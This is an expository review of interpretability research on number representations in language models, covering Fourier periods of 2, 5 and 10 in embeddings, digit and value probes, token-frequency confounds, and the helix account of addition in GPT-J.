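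Arithmetic can also produce circles without co-occurrence patterns. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition with data in which no two integers were correlated, and its number vectors still formed circles. Accuracy stayed at 94% when they kept only the directions containing these sines and cosines, and fell to 3% when they removed only those directions.

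## Periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number embeddings

Researchers find the spikes in number vectors with a Fourier transform taken along the integers. If $e(n)$ is the embedding of the integer $n$, for $n$ from 0 to $N-1$, the transform computes

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,\exp(-2\pi i\nu n)$$

at each frequency $\nu = k/N$. In effect, it multiplies every coordinate by a wave of frequency $\nu$ and adds up the products. A coordinate that rises and falls in step with the wave gives a large total. For other coordinates the products mostly cancel. Adding the squared totals over all coordinates gives the power $|F_\nu|^2$, and a spike at period $T$ means that the power at $\nu = 1/T$ is well above the power at neighbouring frequencies.

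Suppose one coordinate is 1 for multiples of ten and 0 for every other integer up to 999. At $\nu = 0.1$, a period of 10, the wave has the same value at all 100 multiples of ten, so their terms add up and the power is 10. The power is the same at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which are periods of 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. At every other frequency above zero, the terms cancel. Any pattern that repeats every ten integers has all its power above frequency zero at these five periods, so spikes at 2, 5 and 10 may come from one feature, the last digit, rather than three.

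In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition and applied the transform to its number embeddings. The model has a separate token for every integer up to 520. The transform showed peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Other pretrained models without that fine-tuning had similar peaks. *Convergent Evolution* also reports them in Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in non-transformer language models such as Mamba, and in the older GloVe and FastText word embeddings.

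### Why smoothness cannot produce the spikes

On a circle with period $T$, neighbouring integers have a correlation of $\cos(2\pi/T)$. The last column of the table gives the power of each wave in smooth noise, where each vector keeps a fraction $\varphi = 0.99$ of the previous one.

| Period | Turn per integer | Correlation of neighbours | Power in smooth noise, relative to period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
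| 2 | 180° | −1 | 0.10% |
| 2.5 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.29% |
| 10 | 36° | 0.81 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 3.6° | 0.998 | 100% |

In such noise, the power at frequency $\nu$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1 - 2\varphi\cos 2\pi\nu + \varphi^2}.$$

The denominator grows all the way from the slowest wave to the fastest, so the spectrum falls steadily and has no isolated peaks.

Smoothness suppresses waves with period 2, like the one in the nuclear-physics network. A wave with period 10 is fairly smooth, with a correlation of 0.81 between neighbours, but smoothness does not explain why the power at period 10 exceeds the power at 9.9 and 10.1. With 1,000 integers, these are adjacent frequencies, and their power in the smooth noise differs from the power at period 10 by about 2%. Chance does not explain the excess either. If GPT-2 XL's 1,600 coordinates varied independently, random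 variation would typically change the power at one frequency by 2.5%.

Two other side effects of smoothness fail to explain these periods for the same reason. The Fourier transform treats the last integer as a neighbour of 0, and the jump between them adds power at every frequency, but this power also falls steadily as frequency rises. Representing a similarity that fades with the distance between numbers in only a few dimensions causes ringing, but this involves only the slowest waves, so it adds nothing at period 2 or 5.

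The smoothness objection therefore applies only to the components of number vectors that change slowly as the number increases. These include the steady trend from small to large numbers and the circle with a period of 100 that the helix account of addition uses alongside periods of 2, 5 and 10.

### Fast and slow waves in GPT-2 XL's answers

Zhou and colleagues also looked for waves in the model's answers. After fine-tuning on sums such as "Put together 15 and 93", GPT-2 XL answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. The model gives every number token a score, and each layer's output raises some scores and lowers others. For this sum, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and attention layer 40 raised the scores of numbers with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. Waves with longer periods raised the scores of all numbers near 108. The five strongest waves in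 the final scores added up to a wave that peaked at 108, the correct answer.

To test whether the model needs these waves, they removed the parts of the layers' outputs that affect the number scores at chosen frequencies. They set the boundary between slow and fast waves at a period of 10.4, so waves of period 10 fall just on the fast side.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
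|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (period above 10.4) | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast (period 10.4 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The entries are the accuracies that remained. When slow waves were removed from the MLP outputs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. When fast waves were removed from the attention outputs, the answers were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute its remainders.

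The division of labour is convincing, but removing every fast wave does not test the spikes specifically. Scores made only of slow waves form a broad hump, and in any model a small error will shift its top from 108 to 107 or 109. A more specific test would remove only periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Another of their experiments comes closer to this by keeping one period of the layers' outputs at a time. With only period 2, the model's answers still had the right parity 99.59% of the time. Its answers scattered around the correct sum when only period 520 was left, and over 96% of them were wrong.

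Zhou and colleagues attribute the fast waves to pretraining. A GPT-2 XL trained only on the addition problems, from random weights, had no spikes and reached 94.44% accuracy, with every answer within 2 of the right one. The smallest GPT-2, trained the same way, reached only 53.95%. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained model's embeddings, froze them, and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. The pretrained embeddings clearly help, but they differ from random ones in many ways besides the spikes, including the smooth ordering of numbers by size, and nobody repeated the experiment with the spikes filtered out.

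The mistakes of larger models are also consistent with these periods. The error was a multiple of 10 in 73% of Phi-2's wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's, and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. This suggests that the models handle the last digit separately, but it isn't specific evidence of waves, since a person who forgets to carry a 1 also misses by 10 or 100.

### Probes for digits

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from such mistakes. When Llama 3 8B adds between four and eight numbers and gets the sum wrong, about 80% of the errors affect a single digit, often not the last. They suspected that the model stores each digit separately, so they trained a linear map $P$ for each digit that sends the internal vector $h$ to a point on a circle:

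$$P h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{b}\right),$$

where $t$ is the digit and $b$ the base. They trained the maps on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. A number counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 2000 | 0% | 0% |

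These are averages over layers from the third upwards. Llama 3 has one token for each number up to 999 and Mistral has one for each digit, so the advantage of base 10 does not depend on the tokenizer splitting numbers into digits. In layer 14 of Llama 3, the probes also correctly decoded 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty", without any training on number words.

The low scores for other bases are harder to interpret, because the tasks are not equally hard. In base 2, the last digit has a period of 2, which is one of the spikes, but a correct answer also needs ten more digits, with periods of 4, 8, 16 and so on. In base 2000, the whole number is one digit, and neighbouring numbers are only 0.18° apart on the circle, compared with 36° for the last digit in base 10, so a model could store a number's size quite well and still score zero.

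In base 10, the last digit repeats every 10 numbers, the tens digit every 100 and the hundreds digit every 1,000. Only the last digit requires a wave with a short period. A smooth circle with period 100 would be enough to read the tens digit, but only with very little noise, because 39 and 40 would each lie 1.8° from the boundary between a tens digit of 3 and one of 4. Smoothness therefore cannot explain the success on the last digit.

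Levy and Geva also cite PCA plots, which are weaker evidence. In layer 2 of Llama, the numbers up to 999 form a half-circle, and the numbers below 100 form a second one. They interpret this shape as a sign of circular digits, but PCA produces an arch for any smooth open sequence. In another plot, they averaged the representations of all numbers with the same tens digit, and the ten averages formed a circle. Smooth noise can also produce a circle. Because 99 is next to 100, averaging over the hundreds joins the group with tens digit 9 to the group with tens digit 0, and the ten groups form a ring if similarity fades over about a hundred integers.

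The circular probe could succeed even if the digits did not lie on a circle inside the model. If the model had ten unrelated vectors for the ten possible last digits, a linear map could send them to ten evenly spaced points on a circle without any error. The spectrum is better evidence because ten unrelated vectors of equal length would give equal power at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, but Zhou and colleagues do not list 3⅓ among the peaks for GPT-2 XL's embeddings.

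Levy and Geva then tried to change individual digits in layer 3 of Llama, using prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Reversing the signs of a vector's two coordinates on the circle should move a digit by 5, turning 375 into 325 if it is the tens digit. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, and a similar change along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. They had to enlarge the reversed part by a factor of 19 to get this effect. The circle's directions clearly influence the answer but usually don't determine it, and Levy and Geva allow that the model may also store the number in other ways.

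### Probes for whole numbers

*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui) found that a linear probe can estimate the numbers in addition problems from a model's internal vectors. The estimates correlate well with the true values but rarely match them exactly. A linear probe should behave this way if the vectors follow a smooth curve with short-period waves added, because it mostly picks up the overall trend.

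Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built sines and cosines into the probe instead. For each candidate integer, the probe compares a learned projection of the embedding with a learned mixture of waves evaluated at that integer. They tested it on the embeddings of 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, training it with a twentieth of the numbers left out at a time and then using it to identify each omitted number from all 1,000 candidates. The probe was almost perfect in nearly every model and always beat linear, logarithmic and binary versions. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, it misidentified four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999.

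The probe scores zero on two controls, random vectors and shuffled embeddings. Neither control varies smoothly from one integer to the next, so both are easy to beat. Still, the probe must distinguish 437 from 436 and 438 without having been trained on 437, and a wave that turns by 36° or more per integer makes this far easier than a slower wave does.

They also asked whether misread numbers cause arithmetic errors. The addition test used operands from 1 to 499, so the only misread number that could appear was 4. It was in about 0.4% of the pairs but 4.6% of the small Llama's addition errors, more than ten times its share. In subtraction, where three of the four misread numbers could appear, they were in about 0.6% of the pairs and 0.4% of the errors, so there was no excess. Adjusting the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern lowered the error rate on additions involving those numbers from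 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception. Its number embeddings are irregular and the probe decodes them poorly, yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic evidently does not require clean waves in the embedding table, though later layers may build them.

A follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), moved from the embedding table to the layers above it and from bare numbers to numbers in ordinary sentences. Its new probe learns the frequency, phase and strength of each wave. The two wave-based probes read the number correctly over 80% of the time in all but two of the settings tested, and over 90% in most. The first and last layers were the hardest to read. A probe trained on every layer except one usually worked on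 the omitted layer too, so the format changes little across layers.

Štefánik and colleagues call the representation almost universal, partly because the 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all the models they compared. This agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because they chose 63 as the largest count with perfect agreement. Any two sets of embeddings that change smoothly from one number to the next would also largely agree, since the slowest waves are strongest in both. Their comparison group, random pieces of words, has no natural order and so no smoothness. They also report leaving out models above 30 billion parameters, which would exclude OLMo 2 32B.

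Their steering experiment is better evidence that the model uses the pattern the probe detects. They built artificial vectors that the probe decodes as particular numbers. When the model was about to answer wrongly, they mixed the vector for the correct answer into its upper layers. This corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. They chose the best mixing strength for each layer, which inflates these figures, but the later layers must use at least part of the pattern.

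### The same spikes in token counts

Token frequency, like smoothness, is an uninteresting source of structure in a plot or a spectrum. Writers favour round numbers, so 50 and 100 appear in text more often than 47 and 103. *Convergent Evolution* reports that the Fourier transform of the number-token counts, which are computed without any model, has the same spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

Embeddings can pick up this pattern because they usually differ between common and rare tokens. If any direction in the embedding varies with token frequency, it has spikes wherever the counts do. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on text in which they had replaced every number token with a random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens. This preserved the frequencies but made each number unrelated to the text around it, so the transformer could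 learn that 50 is more common than 47 but nothing else about either number. Its embeddings had almost the same spikes as those of a model trained on the original text.

Spectral peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 are therefore evidence against mere smoothness, but not evidence that a model has learned anything about last digits.

### When a spike is not enough

The researchers wanted a stricter measure than frequency alone, so they tested whether a linear probe can read $n \bmod T$, the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$, from the embedding. They prove that this requires some power at period $T$ or its harmonics ($T/2$, $T/3$ and so on), but that such power is not sufficient. Without it, the $T$ groups of numbers, one for each remainder, all have the same average vector, and a linear probe cannot cleanly separate groups whose averages coincide.

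For the second half, write $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts the complete blocks of $T$ below $n$. With $T = 10$, the number 437 has $r = 7$ and $m = 43$. Now give each number an embedding with just one coordinate,

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

The total power at period $T$ and its harmonics is $NA^2(T^2-1)/12$. This does not depend on $B$, because each remainder occurs once in every block, so the average of $m$ is the same for every remainder.

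If $B$ is tiny, all the numbers ending in 7 gather near $7A$, and a linear probe can read the last digit easily. If $B$ is larger than $(T-1)A$, the blocks don't overlap, so the numbers lie along the line in their usual order and their last digits cycle from 0 to 9. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide a line into at most ten intervals, so its accuracy cannot exceed $1/T + (T-1)/N$. For ten classes and 1,000 numbers, this limit is 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

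The example proves the statement about power, but it does not illustrate a spike well. $B$ raises the power at the frequencies around period $T$ but not at $T$ itself, and the power at the peak is about $(TA/B)^2$ times the power around it. For $T = 10$, the proof requires $B > 9A$, so this factor is at most 1.23, and few people would notice a peak that small.

A more realistic example replaces the $Bm$ term with independent random noise, with a standard deviation of $10A$, added to each number. The peak at period 10 is then about 27 times as high as the background, yet the best possible classifier gets only about 14% of last digits right. The Fourier transform in effect averages over the 100 numbers that share a last digit, which cancels most of the noise, but a probe has to classify each number by itself.

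### What makes the last digit readable

The researchers then trained several kinds of network, mostly of about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfect classification gives 100:

$$\kappa = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

At $T = 10$, the transformer reached a kappa of 85, or 87% accuracy. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network, reached a kappa of 78. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, stayed at chance, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. The LSTM's embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much along some directions that the variation hid the periodic signal. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the token counts, so the model may have learned little about numbers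 beyond how common they are.

The transformer that scored 85 used Muon, a newer optimizer, while the LSTM used the standard AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer scored 72, still far above chance. Adding residual connections, which give a network a residual stream, raised the LSTM to 39 at $T = 10$ and 85 at $T = 2$, so its failure came from how its layers connect rather than from recurrence.

The transformer scored only 63.5 at $T = 5$, although a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. The reason must be that the probe is linear. To read $n \bmod 5$, a probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, but these are on opposite sides of a circle with period 10, and no linear score is highest at two opposite points of a circle. A linear probe therefore needs a separate circle with period 5, and this model's was apparently less clean.

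Changing the training data showed where the last digit comes from. The transformers in the table were trained on altered versions of the same text, and all of them still had the spikes.

| Training data | Kappa at $T = 10$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 | 87% |
| At most 8 numbers per sequence | 77.2 | 79% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 75% |
| At most 2 numbers per sequence | 53.0 | 58% |
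| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 57% |
| 1 number per sequence | 45.0 | 51% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 47% |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 28.8 | 36% |
| Every number drawn at random | Chance | 10% |

Swapping keeps runs of numbers in their natural order but puts them into unrelated text, and it did more damage than preventing any interaction between numbers. The words around a number therefore carry a good deal of information about its last digit. Even a context of two tokens, where the model predicts each token from only the one before it, gave 40.6, presumably because some words tend to precede round numbers and others exact ones. Having several numbers in the context also contributes, raising the result from 45.0 to 77.2, so neither source accounts for the whole effect.

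The last digit can nearly always be read from the number embeddings of released models. The researchers probed eight models, from the smallest GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, and found a kappa of at least 99.4 at $T = 10$ in every one. Spikes alone could not have established this, but the probe results support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion about GPT-2 XL. For remainders after division by 7, which are not apparent from decimal notation, kappa was near chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, where it was 84.4.

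It is less certain whether readable digits help with arithmetic. The model trained on the original text learned 6-digit and 9-digit addition faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the second model couldn't learn anything about numbers from text, including their order, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the last digit.

### Learning the periods from addition alone

*Convergent Evolution* reports that these periods can also arise in transformers trained only on addition problems. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models developed sharp spikes at these periods, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, regardless of the optimizer. When the numbers had up to three digits and the sums were at most 999, the peaks fell at different frequencies depending on the optimizer and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

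The difference comes from the tokenizer, which cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. To add 700 and 600 inside a longer sum, the model must write 300 and carry 1. Each output token is

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000,$$

so the numbers behave like a ring in which 0 follows 999. When every sum fits into one token, nothing ever wraps round. The training examples would look the same if the ring had 1,111 members, and the model has no reason to prefer periods that fit 1,000. A further test with 6-digit addition agrees with this. The spikes and readable remainders appeared when the tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, and did not when most numbers were single tokens.

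The GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from random weights learned no spikes, but its sums never exceeded 520 and always fitted into one token. The spikes in their experiment came from pretraining, though a model without pretraining can learn them from longer sums.

A wave with 37 cycles would fit a ring of 1,000 just as well as waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so the ring alone doesn't explain why those periods appear. To test whether the base matters, the researchers trained networks on 6-digit addition in other bases. In base 15, remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 became readable. In base 16, the peaks landed at arbitrary frequencies and no remainder was readable. They explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a remainder after division by 10 is equivalent to a pair of remainders, after division by 2 and by 5. A network can split base 15 in the same way,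 into 3 and 5, but 16 has no pair of smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, so the problem can't be broken into independent parts. The explanation fits all three bases, though three are few to test it on. It is also somewhat surprising, since the parity of a sum is just as easy to compute in base 16 as in base 10.

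## Adding numbers by rotating a helix

A probe can read a number's last digit from its vector, but that doesn't show that the model uses the digit to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that it does in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They think a model places each number on a generalized helix, which combines one straight line with several circles, and adds two numbers by adding their angles on every circle. Nanda and colleagues had earlier proposed this method, now called the Clock algorithm, for one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. Circles are an obvious choice for modular addition because its answers repeat in a cycle, which ordinary sums don't do.

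Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums $a+b$ in which both numbers lie between 0 and 99.

| Model | Integers with a token of their own | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 0 to 361 | 80.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0 to 557 | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 999 | 98.0% |

The upper limit of 99 keeps every answer within a single token. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, the oldest of the three, because its MLP layers are simpler than Llama's.

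### A line and four circles

They first ran GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. The Fourier transform had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, which *Convergent Evolution* traces to the training text and the tokenizer. When they added 360 to a list ending at 359, the peak at period 2 vanished.

The transform can match the even-odd alternation exactly only when the list has an even length. With 361 numbers, the nearest available frequency captures 64% of the alternation's amplitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this sensitivity to list length a limitation, and rely on later experiments to show that period 2 matters.

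The first principal component jumps at 100. Below 100 it is close to a straight line. They concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently, and restricted the rest of the analysis to inputs from 0 to 99. To describe the line and the waves together, they modelled the vector of the number $a$ as

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^\top, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

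$B(a)$ is a list of $2k+1$ values calculated from $a$. Each column of the matrix $C$ is a direction in the residual stream, and the corresponding value in $B(a)$ sets how far to move in that direction. With $k=1$ the curve is an ordinary helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark used up to four periods (2, 5, 10 and 100). With all four, $B(a)$ contains nine functions, but only eight contribute because $\sin \pi a$ is zero for every integer.

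They took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the peaks in the spectrum. They chose 100 because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10, and they say they are cautious about low frequencies.

To fit the formula at a given layer, they reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions with PCA, used linear regression to find the coefficients, and mapped the result back to the full 4,096 dimensions. The reduction loses no information because there are only 100 different vectors to fit. GPT-J processes text from left to right, so the vector at the first number cannot depend on the second.

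### Working out 17 + 38

On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at an angle of $360a/T$ degrees. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers and drops whole turns.

| Period | Angle of 17 | Angle of 38 | Sum | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
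| 100 | 61.2° | 136.8° | 198° | 55 and 155 |

The straight line gives 17 + 38 directly, which rules out 155 and leaves 55.

The circle with period 100 could in principle do nearly all of this alone, but its numbers are only 3.6° apart, so an error of 1.8° would change the answer. The circle with period 10 determines the last digit and tolerates errors of up to 18°. The circle with period 100 then only needs to distinguish numbers such as 45, 55 and 65, which are 36° apart, so it also tolerates errors of up to 18°. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a similar reason for a circle with period 2, which separates 17 from 16 and 18 when they almost coincide with it on the largest circle.

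Kantamneni and Tegmark tested addition along a line using GPT-J's own vectors. They fitted a line to the first 50 principal components, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, added positions along it, and counted a sum as correct if the result was closest to the right answer. For sums up to 100, fewer than 20% were correct, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Even with an $R^2$ of 0.997, the typical error over the range 0 to 99 is about 1.6. Two such errors combine to about 2.2, so only about 18% of sums would fall within half a unit of the right answer. This shows why short periods would be useful to a model. The experiment doesn't rule out that GPT-J also uses the line, perhaps to estimate the rough size of the answer.

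### Putting the fitted helix back into the model

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. They took the vector at the token $a$ from a run on $a+b$, substituted it for the vector at $a'$ in a run on $a'+b$, and measured how much the score (logit) of the answer to $a+b$ rose. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, using only sums the model gets right.

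They patched in the real vector as the standard for comparison, then replaced it with each of four approximations: the helix fit, the same circles without the line, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial with the terms $a, a^2, \dots, a^9$. The table gives the highest score each reached at any layer. For the other five tasks, they refitted the curves but otherwise changed only the prompt.

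| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a/5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $1.5a$, for even $a$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a \bmod 2$ | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

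For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real vector, and PCA recovers 74%. The first nine principal components retain more of the variance than any other nine directions, so the helix can't be a closer copy of the vector. It must do better because it keeps the parts that matter for the sum and drops parts that don't.

PCA beats the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. The equation is the most informative of the three, because the model only has to repeat the number $a$. If the helix held all the information GPT-J stores about which number is in the prompt, it should be enough for copying that number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the vectors probably contain more structure than the formula captures, and limit their firm conclusion to addition.

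The scores measure only how much a patch raises the right answer's logit. If the answer is 55, a patch that raises the logits of 54, 55 and 56 gets the same credit as one that raises only the logit of 55. On the parity task, a degree-nine polynomial cannot alternate between even and odd numbers from 0 to 99, but it still scores 0.88, compared with 0.98 for the real vector, so some of the patch's effect must have little to do with parity. Logits are also on a logarithmic scale, so the helix's shortfall of 1.13 on addition makes the right answer about a third as likely relative to any answer whose logit is unchanged.

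In an ablation, removing the helix's directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as badly as removing the whole vector. Addition evidently depends on these few directions, but they include the slow ones that contain much of the information about a number's size, and the paper reports no comparison with removing the polynomial's directions or the leading principal components.

### Which controls are hard to pass?

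Kantamneni and Tegmark checked that their formula could not fit arbitrary data. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting "helix" had no useful effect on the model's answers. This is expected, because eight working functions would explain only about 8% of the variance of 100 shuffled vectors. Shuffling also destroys smoothness, so the polynomial would pass the same test even though it is not a helix.

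They also fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the remaining 20%, and the helix and the circles still beat PCA. This guards against overfitting but provides little evidence about the shape, because a fit that omits 47 will usually include its neighbours and several other numbers ending in 7.

The polynomial is the better control for smoothness, although the paper introduces it only as another baseline. It can change direction at most eight times between 0 and 99, so it fits slow curves well but cannot fit a wave that completes ten cycles. On an ideal random walk of 100 vectors, it would explain about 91% of the variance, compared with roughly 83% for the full helix formula. If GPT-J's addition depended only on smooth variation, the polynomial should recover at least as much of the effect as the helix, but it recovers 37% and the helix recovers 86%.

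That gap is the paper's strongest result, and it comes from the short periods. GPT-J uses some feature of $a$ that repeats every few integers, which no smooth curve captures.

It is harder to say whether that something is a set of circles. The polynomial would also fit poorly if each last digit had its own unrelated vector. A pattern that depends only on the last digit can contain nine independent waves, and the periods 2, 5 and 10 account for five of them. The helix fits well with those five, which suggests that the digits have some circular order, but a fit with all nine would have been a useful comparison.

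### The line and the circle with period 100

It is harder to tell whether the slow part of the helix is a circle. The numbers from 0 to 99 go around a circle with period 100 exactly once, so no two of them share an angle. A wave that doesn't repeat within the data could be part of a circle or of almost any other slow curve. Extending the range to 200 or 300 would not easily settle the question, because GPT-J's first component jumps at 100.

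Smoothness alone would produce both slow parts of the helix, the linear component and the period-100 component. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's random walk, the first principal component is a half-cycle and the second is a full cycle. A straight line explains 98.6% of the variance of the half-cycle, and over 100 numbers the full cycle has a period of exactly 100.

The line and the circle with period 100 together explain 82% of the variance of such a walk, almost as much as its first three principal components. A cubic polynomial, which also has three terms, explains 81%. A good fit with these three functions therefore cannot distinguish a helix from a smooth path with no built-in structure.

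Their continuity test has the same weakness. They fitted a helix with only the period of 100 to all the numbers that do not end in 3, then projected 3, 13, and so on up to 93 onto it. Each landed about where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. They take this as evidence that the numbers lie on a continuous curved surface, or manifold. But the fit already included 92 and 94, and any smooth curve through those would put 93 in between. The same test with a period of 10 would have been much more informative. It would require predicting where the digit 3 belongs on the circle from the other nine digits, and ten unrelated digit vectors would fail it.

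The line is hard to assess for a different reason. Over 0 to 99, the values of $a$ and $\sin(2\pi a/100)$ have a correlation of −0.78, so each can substitute for much of the other. In GPT-J the two corresponding directions also overlap, while the other columns of $C$ are mostly at right angles. Dropping the line lowers the addition score only from 7.21 to 6.83. GPT-J may rely on the circles and hardly need the line, without which the shape is not a helix, but it is equally possible that the large circle made up for the missing line.

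The slow part is still useful. In Pythia, when the formula could include only one circle, the best choice was the one with period 100. The model clearly needs to represent roughly how large a number is, but nobody has proved that it stores the size as an angle. One could test this by keeping the periods 2, 5 and 10 and replacing the period-100 circle with $a^2$ and $a^3$. If the patched model adds equally well, the period-100 circle is just a convenient way to describe a smooth curve.

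GPT-J's mistakes suggest that the slowly changing parts of its number helix, the line and the largest circle, are the least reliable. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% are too high by exactly 10. These answers are still correct on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was forgetting to carry. If it were, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference across more than 400 such errors. They instead suspect the final step, which turns the result into scores for the answer tokens. Those scores rise and fall with a period of 10 and usually tend to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low.

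Later work on Llama 3.1 8B gives mixed evidence about the period of 100. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to read the angle of a sum at every period up to 150. They could pick out periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, but for longer periods the signal was strong and "more diffuse". Vectors that varied slowly, with no particular long period, would also produce this pattern. They kept 50 and 100 partly because these periods suit base 10.

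One of their patching experiments, however, gives some evidence for a circle with period 100. When they copied the model's internal result for "six months after August" (8 + 6 = 14) into an addition prompt, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose. The patched directions apparently determine the sum only up to a multiple of 100. The numbers 14 and 114 share a point on a circle with period 100 but are far apart on a line or a slow open curve. This is better evidence for the large circle than anything in the original fits, though it concerns sums in Llama rather than input numbers in GPT-J, and separate features for the tens digit and the last digit could also raise the probability of 114.

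### From two helices to one in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds in four steps:

1. It represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, the equals sign.
3. MLPs 14 to 18, with some help from attention, combine them into helix($a+b$).
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads turn helix($a+b$) into scores for the possible answers.

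The first evidence for the third step comes from the residual stream at the equals sign. At some layers, patching in a fitted helix($a+b$) with nine functions restored the answer better than patching in 27 principal components. This comparison favours the helix somewhat. By the late layers, the vector has to depend on $a+b$ because the model is about to output it, and the number tokens have the same short periods as the helix. Almost any method of addition would therefore leave a vector there that a helix in $a+b$ fits well. The earlier layers are more informative because the model has not yet started to write the answer.

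Kantamneni and Tegmark patched attention heads and MLPs separately to find out which parts of the model perform the addition. Patching 20 of the 448 heads restored 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the twenty mainly copy the helices of $a$ and $b$, five mainly write helix($a+b$) to the output, and four do some of both. Replacing each head's output with the fitted helices for its assigned role kept almost 80% of the twenty heads' effect. Some of this agreement is expected, because they had assigned the roles using similar measurements.

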